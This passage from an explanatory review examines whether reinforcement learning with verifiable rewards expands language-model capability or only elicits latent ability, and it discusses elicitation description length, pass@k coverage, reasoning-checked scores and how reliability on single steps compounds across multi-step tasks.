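| 10 | 100% | 3 bits | 21% | 3 bits |
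| 50 | 100% | 3 bits | 56% | 75 bits |
| 100 | 100% | 3 bits | 100% | 300 bits |

In the row for ten words, the second model needed 3 bits for each of the ten training answers, or 30 bits in total. It still hasn't learned 90 of the 100 words, so it needs 2.7 bits on average for a new question, or 27 bits for ten. The EDL is 30 − 27 = 3 bits.

Both models have an EDL of 3 bits at that point, but one translates every word correctly and the other only about a fifth of them. A low EDL by itself could mean the ability was latent or the model has hardly learned anything yet. A low EDL together with a large improvement points to elicitation.

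The EDL per example also moves in opposite directions, falling from 3 bits to 0.03 for the model with prior knowledge of French and rising from 0.03 to 3 for the other. If the second model kept training after it had seen every word, its EDL per example would fall too, because it would have nothing left to learn from the examples. Donoway and colleagues derive a formula for the case where examples arrive in random order, with repeats. For 100 words at 3 bits each, it gives a peak of about 0.9 bits per example after roughly 179 examples.

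Repeated sampling couldn't have distinguished these two models before training. Each had a one-in-eight chance of getting each word right, so their pass@k was the same for every k.

In practice, EDL depends on the training procedure, and a slower learning rate can raise it because the model takes longer to improve. Format can also distort it. A model may use its first examples to learn to begin with "The answer is", so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. EDL measures how much a model's predictions improved, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from understanding or a shortcut. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning, so researchers can't yet apply it directly to reinforcement learning.

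### How little some abilities need

*Bits That Count*, a follow-up presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

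The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand, so they could be sure a skill was present because they had taught it. In a preview of the follow-up work, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, reduced the information the models later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. The EDL pattern also changed from the one the researchers associate with teaching to the one they associate with elicitation. When they shuffled the answers at random, the EDL fell almost to zero, as it should.

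Another way to limit what training can add is to change only a few of the model's weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how far this closes the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a score from 30% to 70%, closing half the gap would mean reaching 50%.

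A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is far too little to store a general method for solving mathematics problems along with all the language it depends on, so the trained parameters must be using something in the rest of the network. But 50% is the best result, not the typical one, and closing the last part of the gap takes many more parameters than closing the first. Some of what full fine-tuning adds could therefore be new, even when half of it is easy to bring out.

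### Answer format as a test case

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from better formatting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward that required the correct number inside an answer tag or a box. They then scored its answers both by the same rule as the reward (strict accuracy) and by counting a correct answer in any format (lenient accuracy).

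| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Most of the measured gain came from putting answers where the marking software would accept them.

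The last row adds evidence from the model's internal activity. Du and colleagues identified patterns that had grown stronger during training, many of them connected with line breaks, new steps and mathematical notation. When they added these patterns to the original model without changing its weights, its results matched the trained model's within the margin of error. Adding random patterns didn't have this effect.

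Longer training gave a different result. After a further 2,000 steps, strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers had the right format. The base model in this comparison had a strict accuracy of 5.0% and a lenient accuracy of 30.0%. If it had formatted 98.3% of its answers correctly, with no change in how often it was right, its strict accuracy would have been about 29.5%. Better formatting therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise in strict accuracy, and the rest came from the model finding more correct answers.

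Those extra correct answers could still come from sharpening. Du and colleagues examined 29 school-level problems that a related model got wrong at temperature 0 before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts, and it was right on 23.5% of individual attempts.

They also tested how much worked examples could achieve without any training:

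| Prompt and model | School-level problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained model, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained model, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On the school-level problems, worked examples produced almost all of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, which is strong evidence that the ability was latent. On the harder problems, they produced only about a third of it. The remaining 16 points may not be new ability, because the same kind of prompt lowered the trained model's score to 45.0% (bottom row), almost exactly the base model's score. The examples may have limited both models' scores, in which case the base model's best score on these problems is still unknown.

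### Does needing little information show that the ability was already there?

These results suggest a general rule: if a model needs very little information to do a task well, it could already do the task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, develop a related idea into a definition. They take the complexity of a task to be the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. A program that can use a language model's weights may be much shorter than one that has to start from nothing. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

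information in the model = length of the shortest program without the model − length of the shortest program with it

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones, counting any training data, prompts or extra weights toward each program's length. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on tasks that covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs of up to 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some of these tasks.

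Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained was harder and typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while later checkpoints that had also been post-trained reached the same level with far shorter ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. But it is a stretch to call an ability latent if it takes gigabytes to bring out, since a file of that size could hold a small language model.

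A small amount of information can also supply something that was missing. An agent might know how to open a particular safe but not have the four-digit combination. The combination is only 13.3 bits of information, but it raises the agent's success rate on a single try from one in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

Training can produce a new ability even when little information comes from outside. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create useful information, and cites AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without human data. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, and the untrained network couldn't play well. It became strong through an enormous amount of practice against itself.

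This example is also a problem for the program-length definition, which puts no limit on how long a program may run. A short program could train AlphaZero from scratch and then play. By this measure, expert play is a simple task, and even the fully trained network contains very little information about it.

The natural reply is to limit the computation used in training as well as the information it provides. Fine-tuning on one demonstration gives a model no chance to practice as AlphaZero did, so the inference to a latent ability remains strong. The inference is much weaker for long reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but a large run may include millions of attempts and a great deal of computation, which could build a skill the base model lacked.

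Researchers can also run the same light training on a model known to lack the ability. If the training works only on the model under study, the difference must come from what that model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included randomly initialised networks in their comparison and found that strong performance first became accessible after pretraining, so the short programs alone could not account for it. The result doesn't show whether pretraining produced the whole ability or only parts that the programs then combined.

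How quickly a model learns is a less dependable sign. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identification codes for medical terms. Early in fine-tuning, it learned codes it had some latent knowledge of at a rate of 21.1% per epoch (one pass through the training data), and the others at 9.7%. That is a ratio of about two to one, whereas the EDL experiments found ratios of ten to one or more. A model that learns a particular fact quickly may have half-known it already, or the fact may just have been easy to learn.

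For a safety assessor, the difference between unlocking an ability and completing one may matter less than who can supply what is missing. If a single ordinary example is enough, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can supply it, and the assessor should treat the ability as within their reach. If the missing information is secret, like the combination to a safe, only someone who knows it can supply it, even if it is just as short.

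## The argument that reinforcement learning adds reliability and not capability

The best-known case for the view that RLVR only sharpens a model comes from Yue and colleagues. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model solves a problem at least once in a large number of attempts, the problem is within its capability. Pass@k at large k therefore measures what a model can solve.
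2. At large k, base models match or beat their RLVR versions.
3. The solutions that the trained models write are already likely under the base models.
4. RLVR therefore makes a model find correct solutions more often, but doesn't enable it to solve anything new.

Other researchers have since challenged all three premises, and the conclusion has weaker and stronger versions that need different evidence.

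### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had already trained. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from school-level word problems to AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest. They also tested models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on programming, and a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with pictures.

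The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30% ahead but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts per problem.

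To see how the pattern develops during training, they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard RLVR algorithm, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested the model on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
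| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3.2 points, and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

The trained models also solved largely the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

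Base models do not always end up ahead of their trained versions. Yue and colleagues also compared six RLVR algorithms on the same Qwen model. At 256 attempts, three of the six trained models scored slightly above the base model on the new olympiad problems, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. None of these leads was larger than about six problems, so the results are still consistent with the claim that base models match their trained versions.

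### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could plausibly guess one correctly in 1,024 attempts. If many of the base models' rare successes were lucky guesses, the first premise would fail.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning themselves. They took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and looked for at least one right answer with valid reasoning. On the school-level problems, they found one in 24 of 25 cases for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after removing problems with easily guessed answers, they found one in five of six cases for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing also can't explain why the base models caught up in programming.

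These checks cover few problems, and it isn't obvious what should count as valid reasoning. One of the two solutions printed as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem describes a town of 900 people, gives the number who own each of four items and the numbers who own exactly two or exactly three of them, and asks how many own all four. The model finds the right equation, but it writes a sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out and give the right answer, 73. Whether this solution counts as valid depends on how much weight the marker gives to correct arithmetic as opposed to the method.

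*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The measure uses the standard pass@k estimate, with the number of these successes in place of the number of correct answers.

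One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of the same model. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff, so the base model can't have memorised its solutions.

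The result didn't hold everywhere. The two models were much closer on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between the benchmark, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers, and the training data, which had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. When they tested a distilled 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, even CoT-Pass@K showed no clear gap in mathematics at large k.

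Another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, checked the reasoning in every solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported separate scores for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. They read only some of the solutions themselves, from problems on which the base model had a few right answers but the checking model had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. In one of these solutions, the base model had assumed that a rhombus must be a square and still reached the right answer.

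Checking three times helps less than it seems to, because a judge that misses a flaw once will often miss it again. The judge's wrong rejections can also hurt the base model more. A trained model may have hundreds of good solutions to a problem, and only one has to pass. If the base model has just one, a single wrong rejection removes the problem from its score. The judge was also instructed to treat missing steps as errors, so a model that writes less down could score lower without reasoning any worse. Wen and colleagues mention that their results could also mean training taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

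In a repeat of the training run, the judge still found flaws in the trained model's reasoning for about 30% of its right answers on a typical training problem that the model had almost completely mastered.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, rewarding right answers favours correct reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 20% of attempts reason correctly. The average reward is then 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning score on average 0.64 above this and those with flawed reasoning 0.16 below it, so training makes correct reasoning more common even though the verifier checks only the answer. The proof fails if flawed reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer, and it assumes the model already reasons correctly some of the time. It therefore explains how RLVR makes a model's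 existing correct reasoning more common, but gives no reason to expect reasoning that the base model never produced.

The programming results challenge the second premise more directly, since they don't depend on a judge. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model from which its RLVR training started. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model solved more problems on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept its lead on the one version they tested it on, and with many attempts that lead came only from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with a 14-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. Some RLVR training recipes can evidently raise coverage in programming.

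### What perplexity can show about a whole solution

To support the third premise, Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were likely under the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P(token) over all the tokens)

A perplexity of 1.2 means the model gave the tokens a probability of about 83% on average (geometric mean). Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

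"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compares 16 responses from a base model with 16 from its RLVR-trained version on each of two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about as low as on the most predictable of its own. The paper concludes that the base model was already likely to write what the trained model wrote.

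Two problems are very little evidence for a claim about all the solutions a trained model writes, and they were also chosen at random. A better test would use problems that the trained model solves and the base model doesn't, because those are where new reasoning might appear.

Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, which can hide the one that matters. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and depends on one unusual idea, which the base model is a million times less likely to write than an ordinary next step. This multiplies the perplexity by only 1.014, for example from 1.20 to 1.22. The base model would hardly ever find the solution, even though its perplexity would be close to that of an ordinary one.

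A small difference in perplexity can correspond to a very large difference in the probability of a whole solution. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 for olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved. It was 1.28 for the trained model and 1.41 for the base model. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the text about 10^42 times more probable under the trained model. That figure covers only one of the many ways to write a correct solution, so it doesn't measure how much more likely the trained model is to solve the problem.

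Perplexity can therefore show that a base model assigns high probability to the trained model's style of writing, but not how often the base model would reach a correct solution. Repeated sampling measures that frequency directly, so the third premise adds little to the pass@k results.

### Temperature, model size and length of training

RLVR usually makes a model's output less varied. At the same temperature, the trained model's attempts may therefore resemble one another more than the base model's do, which is a disadvantage when only one attempt needs to succeed. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. On one benchmark, the temperature had to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's coverage rose slightly but stayed below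 the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

However, two models with the same token entropy may still differ in how many approaches they try. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of tokens and of final answers separately. In a comparison that used DAPO-Qwen-32B, RLVR raised average token entropy from 0.18 to 0.29 but cut the entropy of the final answers from 1.61 to 0.61.

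A more serious limitation is that the trained models were small, and their training may have been short. Yue and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, and the longest training run they did themselves had 450 steps. When they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's coverage improved, although the base model still overtook it. They had the resources for only 220 steps at 32 attempts, and they leave open whether much more training could take a model past its base.

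Their own run gives little sign that more steps alone would help, since coverage kept falling as training went on. Wu and colleagues also saw coverage fall in a run that started from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. On one olympiad benchmark, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On AIME 2025, coverage rose slightly before dropping below where it started, so a test of only the final model would have missed the gain.

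### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

If a trained model can no longer solve twenty problems but can solve twenty new ones, its coverage stays the same. *The Invisible Leash?* tracks these gains and losses by sorting problems into four groups: those solved at least once by both models, by only the base model, by only the trained model, or by neither. Wu and colleagues applied this method to mathematics, science, logic, factual questions and programming. They allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, except for the OLMo model, which they tested only on mathematics with 256 attempts per problem.

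| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, and chance can't easily account for this in most rows. A problem with a very low success rate may count as a gain or a loss just because one model happened to solve it and the other didn't. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common. ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains are much too uneven to be chance, while the differences for Phi-4 and OLMo are small enough that they could be.

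The counts also depend on how many problems each base model had already solved. ProRL's base model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems, so ProRL could lose about three times as many problems as it could gain. It lost 6.8% of the problems that its base model had solved and gained 5.7% of the rest. Training therefore brought new problems within the sampling budget at nearly the same rate as it lost old ones. On a benchmark where the base model solved fewer problems, the balance of gains and losses could be quite different.

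ProRL also partly answers the complaint about short training, because its developers designed it for unusually long runs. An earlier version of the same model kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle at the largest numbers of attempts tested, which is better evidence of expanded capability than a handful of newly solved problems. It did worse on other kinds of puzzle. On one that involves counting animals' legs, it solved 28% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

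Wen and colleagues found gains in programming, but Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains across their full set of non-mathematical problems. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 23 problems and lost 47, and Skywork-OR1-7B gained 24 and lost 52.

### How training can erase rare solutions

Rewarding correct answers can make a model less likely to find them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces these losses to the small number of attempts the model makes at each problem during training. The objective alone can't be the cause, because in the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor and no success rate falls.

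GRPO scores the attempts in a group as in the RLVR loop described earlier, but also divides each score by the standard deviation of the rewards. The result is called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as before, the group provides no training signal. (In practice, a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero.)

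Groups with no success are common on problems that the model rarely solves:

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and makes eight attempts each of the ten times the problem comes up in training, there is about a 45% chance that it never succeeds. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from easier problems, which changes the weights it uses for all problems. As it comes to favor the approaches that work on easy problems, it may stop trying the rare approach that worked on a hard one. Once the probability of that approach is close to zero, the model is unlikely to sample it again, and training can't reinforce an approach the model doesn't sample.

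If this account is right, the losses should occur mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Zhou calls these boundary problems and defines them as having a success rate below 10% but a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. This corresponds to success rates between about 0.2% and 10%.

To test the account, Zhou changed GRPO so that it left such problems alone. The unmodified base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training goes ahead as usual. If it fails every time, which happened on about 70% of the training problems, training doesn't use the reward on that problem and penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three runs of each training method. The last two columns come from 3,000 problems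 that the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Boundary problems, change in pass@256 | Boundary problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | −39 points | 654 |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% | +2 points | 91 |

Protection raised both scores and cut the losses among boundary problems by a factor of seven. Since the models hadn't trained on those problems, the losses must have come from updates on other problems, as the account predicts. Simpler remedies helped less in single runs. These included a uniform penalty for moving away from the base model, an entropy bonus, and protecting randomly chosen problems.

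The protected model's pass@256 was also 3.9 points above the base model's. That gain doesn't require any new kind of solution. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 99%. Zhou doesn't claim that the method discovers solutions missing from the base model.

The numbers need independent confirmation. Another of the paper's results tables lists only 201 lost problems across all levels of difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with 654 among boundary problems alone. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those that Yue and colleagues published, to a tenth of a point, on all eight figures that the two papers share. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, and Zhou describes a much longer run than theirs. The calculation about groups without successes doesn't depend on these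 numbers, but the evidence that it explains the lost coverage is weaker than it appears from the table.

### Problems that stay unlearned despite rewards

The account above implies that a model would learn its hardest problems if it sampled enough correct solutions. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that this is often false. They trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model received at least one reward for it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

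| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because Chen and colleagues ran each training three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

They then tried to remove obstacles the training might have created. To make up for the shortage of successes, they sampled four times as many attempts and reused earlier correct ones, so that every group had one correct attempt and seven wrong ones. The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. It also remained when they used groups of 64, fine-tuned the model on correct solutions from a stronger one, or loosened the limits on how much each update can change the model.

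The most likely explanation is that many of the rewarded solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers clearly lower on the unlearnable problems. In one example, the model being trained had to find the volume of a region. It mistook the region for a square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied by one eighth without explanation, and got 32, which is correct. Reinforcing that solution doesn't help the model solve other problems, or even solve the same one reliably.

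The researchers also calculated how training on the model's correct attempts at each problem would change its weights, and compared these changes across problems. The changes for easy problems were similar to one another, so progress on one helps with the rest. The changes for unlearnable problems resembled almost no others, not even those for new problems that GPT-5 had written to need the same strategy. The model could learn to solve the separate parts of an unlearnable problem and still fail to solve the whole problem.

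This bears on the first premise of Yue and colleagues' argument, because a base model's pass@k at large k includes problems like the one about the volume, which the model occasionally gets right without a method it could build on. Some of the capability that RLVR seems to destroy may therefore never have existed. It is unclear how much, because these models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the hand checks of larger models found valid reasoning behind most of the rare successes.

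### Training for at least one success

Ordinary RLVR maximises the average success rate, so an improvement from 0% to 10% on one problem counts as much as an improvement from 90% to 100% on another. The second is often easier to achieve, since the model already solves that problem most of the time. Researchers can give more weight to the first by rewarding pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 4, going from 0% to 10% raises pass@k by 34 percentage points, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only 0.01 points.

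Earlier methods had to sample at least k attempts per problem at every step to do this. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, proved that the same result is possible with ordinary rewards, if training multiplies the reward for each problem by

k(1 − p*)^(k−1)

where p* is the success rate that the model would reach on that problem under ideal training. This is the same expression that weights the Cover@τ curve in the formula for pass@k. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem where p* is 10% and 0.004 where it is 90%. Researchers can estimate p* before training from the base model's success rate, after which a single new attempt per problem is enough.

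They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on older competition problems, then tested both on AIME 2026, which cannot have been in either model's training data. Ordinary training helped most on a single attempt, and its gains shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with k set to 2 or 4 usually produced a smaller single-attempt gain but did better when more attempts were allowed. The Qwen model showed the same pattern on hard programming problems. With enough attempts, the starting model caught up with the ordinarily trained version but remained behind the versions trained with k set to 2 or 4.

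A recipe that rewards rare successes can therefore keep a trained model ahead of its base model at values of k where an ordinarily trained model loses its lead. This weakens the second premise as a general claim about RLVR, because whether the curves cross depends partly on what the training rewards. The method still needs the base model to succeed occasionally, and Matrenok and colleagues point out that better results at large k don't prove that a model has found strategies outside the base model's range.

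### Three conclusions of different strength

Yue and colleagues usually limit their conclusion to current methods. But when they compare RLVR with distillation, which did expand coverage in their tests, they go further and describe reinforcement learning as "fundamentally bounded by the reasoning capacity of the base model". Readers could take any of three claims from the paper, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

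The claim that RLVR didn't expand capability in these experiments is close to true if a problem counts as within a model's capability once the model solves it at least once in several hundred attempts. The trained models in Yue and colleagues' study solved hardly any problems that their base models missed. But if capability requires a 90% chance of success per attempt, training did expand it on the graph-colouring puzzles described earlier.

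The claim that current training recipes rarely expand capability has reasonable support in mathematics at large sampling budgets. In Wu and colleagues' six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the problems the trained models solved were ones the base models had not. But the base models had already solved most of the problems, which left little room for improvement. The programming results conflict, and CoT-Pass@K results on the hardest mathematics suggest that training does expand capability. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and most were trained on a narrow range of problems.

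None of these experiments could establish that RLVR can't expand capability, because a method that fails with one model, training set and budget may succeed with another. The closest thing to a general argument is that a model gets no training signal from a problem it never solves. But it can learn what it needs from other problems, as the small puzzle-solving models described earlier did.

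## How more reliable steps make longer tasks solvable

A model gets no training signal from a task it never completes, but it may already get each step of that task right some of the time. If training on other problems makes those steps more reliable, the model can start completing the whole task even though it never practised it.

Suppose a task has n steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^n. With five steps and p = 0.3, that is 0.3^5 = 0.0024, or about one success in 400 attempts. With p = 0.7, it is 0.168, or about one in six. Raising the success rate per step by a factor of about 2.3 therefore raises the success rate on the task by a factor of about 69.

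| Success rate per step | Five steps | Twenty steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 1 in 29 billion | none |
| 50% | 3.1% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 step |
| 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% | 1 step |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 68 steps |

The effect is larger on longer tasks. Raising p from 50% to 90% less than doubles the success rate on a single step, but it makes a twenty-step task about 127,000 times more likely to succeed. Once steps rarely fail, halving their failure rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, as the last column shows between 90% and 95%. A tester who records only whether the whole task succeeded would see the model go from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and could easily mistake that for a new skill.

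### Training on single operations only

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by training models on one-step problems and testing them on longer ones. They used four invented algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers:

- In the navigation system, the model adds moves forward and back along a line, with letters standing for the digits of base-7 numbers.
- In the rotor system, it adds three letters to three others, going back to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B.
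- In the knitting system, it joins strings of stitches, and a stitch next to its own reversal cancels out. The string "kp" followed by "PK" leaves nothing.
- In the Rubik's cube system, it joins sequences of turns and reduces them to a standard form.

The training set had 3,200 single-operation problems from each system, and the 800 test problems had two to five operations each. Wang and colleagues trained models of 3 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 steps of GRPO, and estimated success rates from 128 attempts per problem.

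Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate among that 22.6% was about 60%. The models had never trained on a problem with more than one operation.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model's success on single steps explained its success on full problems. They split the test problems into single operations, gave the model the correct result of the previous step each time, and multiplied the measured success rates together. The correlation between this product and the model's success rate on the full problem was between 0.69 and 0.96. Before training, both figures had been close to zero for some Llama and Gemma models.

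A high correlation supports the account but doesn't confirm the formula, because the correlation would also be 1 if the true success rate were always exactly half the product. More operations also tend to lower both figures, since a longer problem has a smaller product and is harder in other ways, such as how much the model has to keep track of. A closer test would compare problems of the same length and check whether the success rate equals the product.

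It is also unclear how much of the training was sharpening. The average reward on single operations started near zero, so at first many of the models could hardly do the steps, or couldn't give their answers in the required form, an exact match inside a box. Some of the gain on long problems may come from learning the rules of the systems or the answer format, like much of the early gain in Du and colleagues' experiment.

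The Llama and Gemma models improved a great deal on operations they had been bad at, but got worse at a noticeable number that they had been good at. The Qwen models mostly avoided such losses. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to RLVR's focus on the average reward.

Losses on single steps also multiply. Suppose a task has four steps that each succeed 50% of the time and a fifth that succeeds 90% of the time. Training raises the first four to 80% but lowers the fifth to 10%. The average success rate per step rises from 58% to 66%, but the success rate on the whole task falls from 5.6% to 4.1%. An evaluation that reports only average accuracy on single skills would not show this drop.

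### Whether the longer tasks count as new

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a genuinely new capability because the base models failed all 128 attempts. In their own example of five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, that conclusion depends on the number of attempts. With twenty steps at 0.5 each, no practical number of attempts would change it.

| Task | Success rate | At least one success in 128 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 16,384 attempts |
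|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.3 | 0.24% | 27% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Twenty steps at 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

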